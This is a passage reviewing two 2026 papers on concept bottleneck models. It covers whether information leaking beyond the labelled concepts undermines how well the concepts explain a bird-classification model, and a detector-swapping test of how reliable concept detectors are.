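*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. On bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled coordinates identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as accurately as the first model. It also responded well when a person corrected its concepts, because its training penalised wrong labels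 after such corrections.

For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted coordinates, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as evidence that they use the concepts similarly. But many small weights can together have a large effect, and the larger model did better after a few corrections than the smaller one did with all 22 true concepts. The larger model must therefore use information that the concepts do not contain. The concepts are still useful for correcting it, but they only partly explain its decisions.

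*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes combining the concept detectors of one trained model with the prediction layer of another. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original detectors and prediction layer relied on an encoding that only they shared. Good accuracy after the swap is weaker evidence that the detectors identify the intended concepts. If one model reads the two lamps correctly and another flips both, exchanging all their detectors leaves every label correct, but exchanging the detector for just one lamp would make every label wrong.
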